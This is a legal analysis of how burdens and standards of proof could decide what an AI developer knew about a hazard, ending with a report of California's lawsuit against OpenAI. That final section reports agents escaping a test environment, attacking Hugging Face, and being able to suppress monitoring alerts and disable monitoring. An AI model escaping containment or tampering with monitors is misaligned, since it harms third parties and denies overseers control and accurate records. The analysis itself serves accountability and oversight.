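The file proves that one engineer recorded four successful runs in March, but the head of safety may deny ever hearing of them. The parties may then dispute whether the developer knew of the result when it signed the safety case on 1 May. If the evidence does not settle this, a regulator or court still has to decide, and the rules on proof determine which side loses.

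### Persuasion, production and the standard of proof

"Burden of proof" can mean either of two duties. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker, so the side that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The *burden of production* is the duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a point.

Suppose the engineer testifies that she told the head of safety about the result in a corridor, the head of safety denies it, and the judge finds them equally believable. Whichever side has the burden of persuasion then loses. That side is either the claimant (here, the regulator or injured person), who would have to prove that the developer knew, or the developer, which would have to prove that it did not. The burden of production matters earlier, because a claimant who offered no testimony or records suggesting that anyone knew would lose before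 the developer had to answer.

In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the US Supreme Court struck down a Labor Department rule that let disabled workers, including coal miners, win benefit claims when the evidence was equally strong on both sides. The Court ruled that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies' hearings, puts the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for an order.

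The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker has to be. Most American civil cases require a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. English courts call the same standard the "balance of probabilities". American law requires "clear and convincing evidence" for some serious civil allegations. Courts don't assign that standard a probability, though commentators often put it at about 75%. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

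### Safety before the licence, knowledge after it

Before the regulator issues a licence, the developer should have to show that its model is safe enough, as it does in a safety case. If the regulator is not convinced, it can refuse the licence without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

An accusation that the developer knew on 1 May about the March result may lead to a fine or the loss of a licence, and the usual rule is that the accuser has to prove it. Failing to prove that the model is safe does not prove that the developer hid something, since an honest developer with poor evidence would also fail.

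Both issues could come up at the same hearing. Suppose the regulator finds the March result on 15 September and wants to revoke the licence. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency would normally have to justify the revocation, because it is asking for the order. Congress could instead require a developer to be able to demonstrate safety for as long as it holds the licence. The regulator could then present the March result, ask for an explanation and revoke the licence if the answer was unconvincing. It would need to prove knowledge only if it also wanted to punish the developer.

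### Three ways to allocate the burden

In a second invented case, two researchers at a small university post a paper in Portuguese on their department's website in February. They report that an earlier version of the developer's model broke into a simulated network when they gave it a network scanner. Nobody cites the paper, and the developer's own files contain nothing about the hazard. The new model goes on sale in June and carries out an intrusion in September.

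Assume that the statute counts only what the head of safety and the authors of the safety case knew. (If the engineer's own knowledge counted, the March file would prove the point by itself.)

If the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the hazard, then for the March result they need testimony or records that connect the file to one of these people. The developer controls most of that evidence, so a developer that did know may win because the claimant cannot get it. For the Portuguese paper, the claimant will almost certainly lose, which is probably the right outcome because the developer had probably never heard of it.

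If the developer must prove ignorance, then for the March result it has to account for each person who worked on the safety case, which is feasible if there were twelve of them. For the paper, it has to show that none of the twelve ever came across a document that anyone could open at home without leaving a trace in the company's records. A court might accept their sworn denials, but if it disbelieved even one of them, the developer could lose even though nobody there had read the paper.

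**Documentation raises a presumption of knowledge.** If the claimant proves that someone recorded the hazard before the issue date, the court concludes that the developer knew of it unless the developer shows otherwise. This works well for the March result, since the claimant proves that the file exists and the developer explains who saw it. For the paper, the outcome depends on whose documents count. If any public document triggers the presumption, the developer has to prove that it didn't know of a hazard even when the only record is something a stranger published. The presumption should therefore apply only to the developer's own records and to documents sent to it.

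| | March result in the shared folder | Portuguese paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant proves knowledge | Claimant may lose for lack of access to records | Claimant almost certainly loses |
| Developer proves ignorance | Developer must account for everyone who worked on the safety case | Developer may lose although it probably did not know |
| Presumption from any document | Developer must explain who saw the file | Developer may lose although it probably did not know |
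| Presumption from the developer's own records | Developer must explain who saw the file | No presumption, so the claimant must prove knowledge |

Legislators would also have to decide which burden a presumption shifts. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, a presumption in a federal civil case normally shifts only the burden of production. The head of safety's sworn denial might then be enough to remove the presumption, and the claimant would still have to persuade the court, with the file as one piece of evidence. If the presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, the developer has to convince the court that the denial is true. California's Evidence Code recognises both kinds, so if an AI statute used only the word "presumed", the parties would dispute which kind applied.

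Under the British Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, an insurer has to show that a customer's misrepresentation was deliberate or reckless. But unless the customer shows otherwise, the court presumes that they had the knowledge of a reasonable consumer, and that they knew a matter was relevant if the insurer asked a clear and specific question about it. A similar rule for AI would presume that a developer had the knowledge of a reasonable developer. That would probably include results in its own evaluation folder, but not an uncited paper on a university website.

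### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes the rules of proof for people harmed by software, and does not require claimants to prove that the hazard was known. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The text first published gave the date as 9 December, which was corrected in May 2026. Member states must write the new rules into their own legislation, and no court has yet applied them to an AI model.

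The European Union Directive treats AI providers as manufacturers and software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. The company whose network the model broke into in September therefore could not use the Directive. If the model had also wiped family photographs that one of the company's customers had stored there, she could claim for the destruction of private data, though she might have no financial loss to recover if she could restore them free of charge. She could not claim if the model had only copied the photographs, because the Directive does not cover data leaks.

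She must prove that the model was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The March result would help her prove the defect, no matter who at the company knew about it.

The Directive gives her several kinds of help with proof:

1. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate.
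2. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the model was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
4. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
5. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

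The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, a developer may have to create new documents by compiling what it has, so the customer could ask for a table of all its network-intrusion tests. She does not have to explain how the model works to show that proof is excessively difficult. National law normally sets the standard of proof and, according to the recitals, often requires a high degree of probability. The lower standard of "likely" is meant to help claimants without reversing the burden of proof.

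Even under these rules, she needs some idea of what evidence to ask for, because a court must guard against unspecific searches. If a criminal directed the intrusion, she would also struggle to show that it was an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, because the recitals limit foreseeable use to what could result from lawful behaviour. She would do better to argue that people are entitled to expect a model to refuse requests to carry out intrusions.

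The burden of proof moves to the developer if it claims the exemption often called the development risk defence. The developer must then prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to the recitals from the Council of the European Union, the test is the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, not what the company actually knew. The March result would defeat the defence because an engineer did discover the model's ability, and it would not matter that the head of safety was unaware of it.

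The Portuguese paper is a harder case because of the word "accessible". In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the same defence in the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge had to be accessible when the product went into circulation. Its Advocate General, whose opinion does not bind the Court, thought it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of a study published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, unlike research in a widely read English-language journal. Free online translation and search have since weakened that argument. Even if the paper was inaccessible, the developer would have to prove that it could not have discovered the ability itself, which any competent tester with a network scanner might have done.

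The paper's date also matters, because the test covers the period in which the product remains under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control. If the researchers had posted their paper in July, after the release but before the intrusion, the developer might still be liable. Member states can also remove the defence, but new measures must be limited to specific product categories and justified by the public interest.

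The Directive has no presumption about what a company knew, because a company can be liable without knowing of the hazard. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered fault-based claims and would have had courts presume that a defendant breached its duty of care if it disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. The EU abandoned that proposal in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, so national law governs proof in those claims.

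### Good faith under SB 53

Nobody can use SB 53 to obtain compensation for an omitted hazard. Only California's Attorney General can sue for its civil penalties, and must prove that a statement was materially false or misleading. The California Legislature did not specify who must prove that the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies.

The developer probably has to prove that SB 53's exception applies. Section 500 of California's Evidence Code gives each party the burden of proving the facts essential to its own claim or defence. In *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), a dispute over a lawyer's advertisement, the California Supreme Court applied the general rule that whoever relies on an exemption from a statute must prove that it applies. SB 53's exception looks like an exemption because it is in a separate paragraph from the bans. The developer also has the best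 evidence of what its staff believed.

The developer could reply by citing sections 520 and 521 of the Evidence Code, which place the burden of proof on a party that accuses someone of wrongdoing or of failing to take the required care. Publishing a false statement in bad faith or unreasonably would seem to count as wrongdoing or lack of care, respectively. On this view, the Attorney General would have to prove that the statement was made in bad faith or was unreasonable.

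Under SB 53's rules on whistleblower retaliation, once an employee shows that protected activity contributed to how the company treated her, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The Attorney General could argue from this that SB 53 generally expects developers to justify their conduct. The developer could reply that the legislature knew how to shift a burden and chose not to for statements. The separate wording of the exception still seems the better guide to who bears the burden. If a court agreed, the developer would have to meet only the ordinary civil standard, which California uses unless another law requires more.

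Suppose a large developer claimed in its transparency report that the model could not break into networks, and the claim concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. If the developer bears the burden, the Attorney General has to prove that the claim was false and material, but not that anyone knew. The developer then has to show that it made the claim in good faith and that the claim was reasonable. This is hard for the March result, because the head of safety never searched the shared results folder. For the Portuguese paper, the developer should succeed on both points without proving that nobody had read the paper, because it can show that a normal search of published research would have missed it.

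### What the drug regulator was told

American drug companies have often argued that approval by the Food and Drug Administration should protect them from lawsuits over missing warnings. Courts then have to find out what the company told the agency, much as they would if the developer of a licensed AI model made the same argument.

The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) was a musician who lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it enter an artery. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against that method. Wyeth, the manufacturer, replied that the FDA had approved the label. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three. Federal rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning on its own initiative, so Wyeth had to produce "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the change, which it failed to do.

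In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court explained what counts as clear evidence. More than 500 patients said that Merck's bone drug Fosamax had caused fractures of the thigh bone. Merck had asked the FDA in 2008 for permission to add a warning about "stress fractures", and the FDA had refused. The patients argued that the agency had objected only to Merck's wording. The Court held that a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the manufacturer it would not approve that warning. The Court left that question to judges instead of juries and declined to set a standard of proof such as "clear and convincing".

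Suppose a customer complains that nobody warned it to disconnect the network scanner, and the developer uses a similar defence, that the regulator would not have allowed the warning. The developer would have to show that it gave the regulator the March result, and its licence alone would not be enough. The customer would not have to prove that the developer had hidden the result, or even that anyone senior knew about it.

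*Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) protects companies from a different kind of claim, that they defrauded the FDA. A consultant had helped a manufacturer get bone screws cleared for use in arms and legs. Patients with screws in their spines alleged that the manufacturer had intended that use all along and that the FDA would not have cleared the screws had it known. The Supreme Court held that the patients could not bring this fraud claim under state law, because Congress had left the agency to police such fraud itself. The Court also worried that companies afraid of these lawsuits would submit far more information than officials wanted.

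If a court applied *Buckman* to a federal AI licence, a victim could not base a state-law claim solely on the developer's deception of the regulator. The victim could still sue over the harmful model or the missing warning, unless the statute granted immunity.

Proof is more complicated when a law grants immunity with an exception for dishonesty. Until its repeal in 2023, a Michigan law shielded makers of FDA-approved drugs from liability unless they had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), the Sixth Circuit held that patients could use the exception only if the federal government itself had found fraud. The Second Circuit let patients prove the fraud themselves in *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert* (2006). The Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, leaving the conflict unresolved. An AI statute that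 grants immunity except for concealed hazards should specify who may prove the concealment, because under the Sixth Circuit's approach a regulator too busy or embarrassed to make a finding of fraud could block a victim's case.

### "Proof" of reasonable care in the Senate

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government might be able to block a model's release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

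The proposal would also let the commerce secretary question developers about their precautions, but the reports leave the nature of the burden unclear. Reuters wrote in one version of its story that the secretary could "request proof" that developers were taking reasonable steps, and in another that the secretary could ask for "evidence". A duty to supply evidence is a burden of production, which a developer could meet by sending its test results, however bad they were. A duty to supply proof suggests a burden of persuasion, meaning the developer would also have to convince the secretary. In both versions, developers would have to "demonstrate" reasonable precautions, which fits a burden of persuasion better. But journalists chose these words, and no bill text had been published when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks on 14 September.

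Either duty would concern the developer's current precautions, so the secretary could act without establishing who had known about the March result. If the secretary asked in June how the developer prevented network intrusions and the developer did not mention that result, the omission could become evidence of concealment. Government auditors could also test the model themselves. They might rediscover the ability with the engineer's tools but could easily miss it without them.

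The meaning of "reasonable" was also undecided. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, can already influence what American courts consider reasonable. If Congress left the word undefined, a developer might try to meet its burden by showing it had followed such a framework. That should not be enough if the developer had ignored a warning in its own files.

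The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would put more of the burden of proof on the government, which would have to establish the danger before halting a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither bill would require proof that the developer already knew of the risk.

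The question of whether a hazard was known is more likely to arise in lawsuits by victims. Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

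The Senate talks produced no law before the midterm elections. MeriTalk reported that senators left for the recess without advancing a broad AI package. In November, Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

### The cost of each kind of error

How sure a decision-maker should be depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the developer knew of the hazard. Let C1 be the harm from wrongly finding that it knew, and C2 the harm from missing a real concealment.

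- A finding of knowledge is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1.
- A finding of no knowledge is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C2.

A finding of knowledge is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2. Rearranging gives:

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If missing a concealment and wrongly finding one are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, the ordinary civil standard. If missing a concealment does four times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.2. If a wrongful finding does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 0.91. The English jurist William Blackstone used this ten-to-one ratio to compare convicting the innocent with freeing the guilty.

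Moving the burden of persuasion to the developer alone changes the outcome only when knowledge and ignorance are equally likely. A developer that has to prove its ignorance on the balance of probabilities still wins whenever ignorance is more likely than not. To reach a threshold of 0.2, the law would also have to make the developer prove its ignorance to a standard of 80%.

Some invented figures show what that would mean for the March result. Suppose results like this one reach the head of safety 30% of the time. If she knew of the result, there is an 80% chance that the server recorded her opening the folder that week. If she did not, the chance is 20%, because she sometimes opens it for other reasons.

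| Evidence | Probability that she knew | Finding at 0.2 | Finding at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access record available | 30% | Knew | Did not know |
| Record shows that she opened the folder | 63% | Knew | Knew |
| Record shows that she did not | 10% | Did not know | Did not know |

At a threshold of 0.2, the developer loses unless it produces the access record, so it has a strong reason to keep such records and hand them over. But if no record exists, it loses because of what usually happens in other cases. Among 100 developers in that position, the rule would wrongly find that 70 had known. With C1 set at 1 and C2 at 4, those 70 mistakes give a weighted error of 70, while finding in favour of all 100 would miss 30 concealments and give a weighted error of 120. The calculation therefore favours the rule even though it is wrong in most of these cases.

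If the probability that anyone relevant had read the Portuguese paper were 2%, it would not meet even the low threshold for a finding of knowledge. A 2% probability would justify that finding only if a missed concealment were more than 49 times as harmful as a wrongful finding.

The four-to-one ratio is open to dispute. A missed concealment does the most harm if the regulator cannot stop a dangerous model without proving that the developer knew about the danger. If the regulator can suspend the model on the March result alone, a mistake about what the developer knew exposes nobody to it. The remaining harm is that a dishonest developer escapes punishment and others may copy it. C2 is then lower, which raises the threshold back towards 0.5 or above.

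The harm a wrongful finding does also depends on what it leads to. Adding a condition to a licence may delay a product by a few weeks, whereas a finding of fraud can end a career. A single standard of proof would be too high for adding a condition or too low for finding fraud.

### Fairness, access to evidence and proving a negative

A finding that a company knew of a danger and hid it condemns the people involved, and many would object to making that finding when the probability that it is true is 30%, even if the calculation favoured it. The calculation can include this objection only by raising C1, and no market price or accident record shows by how much. The objection is strongest in criminal cases. American prosecutors have to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that could have shifted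 the burden of proving intent to the defendant. A statute therefore could not require a developer to prove that it did not know of a hazard if knowledge was an element of the crime.

The developer's control of the evidence is the best reason for shifting the burden of proof in civil cases. American courts sometimes relieve a party of proving facts that only its opponent knows. But in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the Supreme Court refused to do so for parents who challenged a school district's plan for their disabled child. The Court accepted that schools had more information, but noted that Congress had addressed this by giving parents access to records and an independent evaluation. By the same reasoning, a claimant who can obtain the developer's test records has a weaker case for shifting the burden.

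Access to a developer's records does not help if the developer never made them or has destroyed them. The recitals from the Council of the European Union treat a product without legally required logging as breaching safety rules, which leads a court to presume that the product is defective. An AI statute that required developers to keep their test results could similarly have courts presume that a developer knew of a hazard when the relevant records are missing.

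A developer can more easily prove that it did not know of a hazard if the statute limits whose knowledge counts, for example to the people who prepared or signed the safety case. Both sides can question everyone on that short list, whereas it may be impossible to prove that nobody in a workforce of several thousand knew.

A presumption limited in this way seems fairer than either of the other allocations. The claimant would have to prove that, before the issue date, the hazard appeared in the developer's own records or in a document it had received. For compensation and changes to the licence, the developer would then have to persuade the decision-maker that nobody on the list knew of the hazard. For a fine, the developer would only have to produce evidence of ignorance, and the authority would still have to prove knowledge. The presumption would not apply in criminal prosecutions. Congress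 is far from adopting a proposal this specific. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on 4 December about which core ideas could make it into final legislation.

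## Evidence of what a developer knew and when

In the invented example, the date someone recorded the March result may raise a presumption of knowledge. Even then, the outcome may depend on when the head of safety or another author of the safety case learned of the result.

### Logs, messages, reports and witnesses

The table sets out what six kinds of evidence could prove about 1 May, when the developer signed the safety case.

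| Evidence | What it can help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | The March test took place, with a particular model, set of tools and result | Whether anyone working on the safety case saw it |
| Internal messages | Who discussed the result, and when | What the writer meant, and whether the recipient read the message |
| Earlier system card | The company had publicly acknowledged the ability in an older model | Whether the new model still had it |
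| Outside evaluator's report | The evaluator found the hazard and sent the report on a certain day | Whether anyone opened it, and whether it applied to the release version |
| Incident register | The company had recorded an event by a certain day | When staff first learned of it, unless the register gives that date too |
| Employee testimony | Conversations that left no written trace | The exact date, if the witness is relying on memory |

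A log's timestamp comes from a computer's clock, and whoever controls the computer may be able to change the clock or edit the file. Backups, bills for computing time and engineers' calendars are much harder to falsify all at once.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. If last year's card described a successful simulated intrusion, the developer could hardly claim on 1 May that it had never considered the possibility, though it might honestly believe that later training had removed the ability. Developers also revise these cards after publication, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's, so a claimant needs a copy of the card as it stood on the relevant date.

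Outside evaluators keep their own copies of their reports, which the developer cannot delete. Their drafts may include findings that the final version leaves out. If a draft of 20 April mentioned an intrusion and the final report of 28 April did not, the emails sent between those dates should show who asked for the change.

An insider's frank statement may come too late to show what a developer knew at launch. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over GPT-4o's effect on a user's mental health, the plaintiff argues that OpenAI knew the model was dangerous. His lawyers quote a warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jan Leike posted those words on 17 May 2024, just after leaving his job leading safety research at OpenAI and four days after the company launched GPT-4o. The post therefore cannot show that managers had received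 the warning by launch day. Leike's testimony about what he told them before then would be much better evidence.

Accounts from unnamed witnesses are weaker evidence still. Axios cited more than two dozen sources when it reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Lawyers cannot cross-examine unidentified sources, and the report does not establish what any particular manager had heard or when. It does give investigators a reason to ask for the tests that the sources described.

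### Mark Forkner's messages

Internal messages that look conclusive may still fail to convince a jury. Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX and dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration officials who decided what training pilots would need. On 15 November 2016, after a simulator session, he told a colleague in a chat that the MCAS software was "running rampant" and added, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

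Prosecutors argued that Forkner learned that day that MCAS could operate at low speeds, and then kept this from the officials. The officials' report of July 2017 did not mention MCAS. The prosecutors' case was about his silence over the next eight months, so they did not need to show that his earlier statements were deliberate lies. A manager who opened the March file on 20 May and said nothing before the regulator granted the licence would be in a similar position.

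Forkner's lawyers argued that he had been complaining about a faulty simulator, that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, and that the government had made him a scapegoat. A judge dismissed two of the six charges before trial. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of the other four, all wire fraud charges, after deliberating for less than two hours.

Jurors do not give reasons, so the acquittal does not establish that Forkner was ignorant of the change. The prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had schemed to defraud airlines of money, which is much more than proving he knew about a hazard. A regulator that only had to show knowledge on the balance of probabilities might have succeeded with the same messages. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, but a company may have many reasons to settle, and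 no jury tested that admission.

A chat message is therefore most useful alongside other evidence of what its writer had just seen and what they did next. If the engineer in the invented example wrote "guess our safety case is toast" on 3 March, she might have been describing a proven ability, a suspicious result or a bug in her script. The transcripts from that day would help determine which.

### What a cryptographic fingerprint proves

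A developer can protect itself against the charge that it wrote a document after the event. A *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The developer could use it like this:

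1. On 1 May, it calculates the fingerprint of its May test report and publishes the string in a newspaper. The report itself stays secret.
2. In September, it gives the report to the regulator.
3. The regulator calculates the fingerprint again and compares it with the one in the newspaper.

If the two strings match, the report existed in exactly this form by the time the newspaper printed the string. The match does not show that the report's results are true, or that the developer had no other reports. The check would still succeed if the developer had fingerprinted the May report and left the March result in its folder. A dishonest developer could also publish fingerprints of two reports with opposite conclusions, and later reveal only the one that suited it.

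Short files need a long random number added to them so that outsiders can't work out the contents from the fingerprint. Without one, if a file contained only the number of successes in 20 runs, an outsider could fingerprint all 21 possibilities and see which one matched.

### Numbered test registers

To expose missing results, a regulator needs to know which tests the developer planned. It could require the developer to register each test of a listed dangerous ability before running it. The entry would give the model version, the tools, the number of runs and the definition of success, and the developer would have to add the result by a deadline. In the invented example, part of the register might look like this:

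| No. | Registered | Planned test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 3 March | Network intrusion, 20 runs, with a network scanner | None entered |
| 42 | 9 April | Help with biological weapons, 200 questions | Below the red line |
| 43 | 30 April | Network intrusion, 10 runs, without a scanner | 0 successes |

A reviewer who reads about test 43 in the safety case can see that the developer had planned a larger test in March with better tools (test 41) and never entered the result. The reviewer can ask what happened to that test without a tip-off or any suspicion of fraud.

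Fingerprints can prevent the developer from secretly rewriting the register. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, and the regulator receives the latest fingerprint every day. If someone deletes entry 41, the fingerprint in entry 42 no longer matches the entry before it. The developer could recalculate every later entry to hide the deletion, but the latest fingerprint would then differ from the one the regulator already holds.

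Medicine offers good evidence that a register exposes missing results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared published articles with the Food and Drug Administration's own files on 74 trials. Companies had to register trials with the agency in advance if they wanted to use the results to support an application. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals could not have known how many trials had disappointing results.

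The comparison worked because a drug trial is expensive and hard to run unnoticed. An engineer can test a model in an afternoon, and if she does it out of curiosity, she may never register the test. Testing software could issue a registration number automatically whenever someone gives a model attack tools, and an auditor could compare the register with records of computing time. Neither method would detect tests that an employee runs by typing a few prompts by hand. A register also cannot stop someone from entering a false result, although it would conflict with the transcripts.

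### *California v. OpenAI*

The most important case so far on what an AI developer knew is a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's allegations have not been tested in court. They concern OpenAI's testing, not a licensed deployment, so there is no licence application or issue date against which to compare what OpenAI knew. The closest substitutes are the dates on which OpenAI assured the public that its tests were secure.

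The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains three main allegations about what OpenAI knew before the attack:

- It had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
- It knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could act destructively, and it deliberately left out or removed safeguards when experimenting with them.
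- In the preceding weeks, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

A general warning about AI and hacking proves little about a particular test. The allegation about removing safeguards is more useful to the state because it connects a known ability with the conditions that made that ability dangerous. The signs of escape could matter most, but staff who "ignored" them must have seen them, whereas having "missed" them shows at most that staff should have known.

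OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Records of who received and opened internal alerts could help establish whether that is true. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to an independent review described in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), but these are less useful because their existence does not show that any person had read them.

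After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The researchers' view could be some of the state's best evidence if they wrote it down before July, but it would be much weaker evidence of what the company knew beforehand if they formed it while investigating the attack.

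#### Eighty incidents and their dates

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When the state sued, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The article notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

The figure also does not show how many incidents OpenAI knew about in early July. Since the attack, the company has reviewed its models' past activity, so it may have discovered some incidents months after they happened. For example, the state alleges that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. But the state also lists foreign government databases among the targets of attacks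 that OpenAI and others identified after July. If the Australian incident is one of these, it shows that the hazard existed in June, but not that OpenAI knew about it then.

An incident register should therefore record when the event happened, when an automated system first flagged it, and when a person first understood it. The last two times can differ. According to the state, OpenAI's systems detected within minutes on 20 September that an agent had escaped during a training run, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

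A missing alert may be even weaker evidence of a developer's ignorance than an unread one. In the lawsuit, Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer that relies on an empty log to prove its ignorance should have to show that the model could not have tampered with the log.

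#### The subpoena and OpenAI's reply

California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September, his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it sent a small amount of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office also told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI has not answered "detailed questions" about the incidents (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

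OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. Both sides may be partly right, since the state learned the figure of more than 80 from OpenAI. A refusal to answer in the autumn would not prove what staff knew in July. Messages to outsiders are also unlikely to establish that, because the main evidence would be internal alerts and conversations.

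Pusateri also said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals. But if the labs had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI's other points, reported by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, were that it had since published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps are more relevant to what a court should order than to what OpenAI knew.

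#### The claims and the rival lawsuits

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still argue that OpenAI broke SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice. But press accounts of the claims mention no such argument, and the state is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, not SB 53's $1 million. The omission does not clear OpenAI of earlier complaints about its compliance with SB 53. When the Midas Project made one in February, Bonta's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

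California may not need to prove knowledge for every part of its case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. Knowledge could matter more to the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The case against OpenAI involves the company's own experiments, not the promotion of a product, so a court may not apply the same requirement.

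Two other filings differ on what OpenAI knew. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls that lawsuit "completely without merit". Florida's Attorney General, by contrast, said several dozen hacks, including attempts on two federal agencies, happened "without the Defendants' knowledge" (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*).

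The filings do not directly contradict each other, because they cover different sets of incidents. They show that ignorance is not always a defence, since Florida uses OpenAI's ignorance as evidence that the company had lost control of a dangerous product. The nonprofit instead uses OpenAI's knowledge as evidence that the hacking was unlawful.

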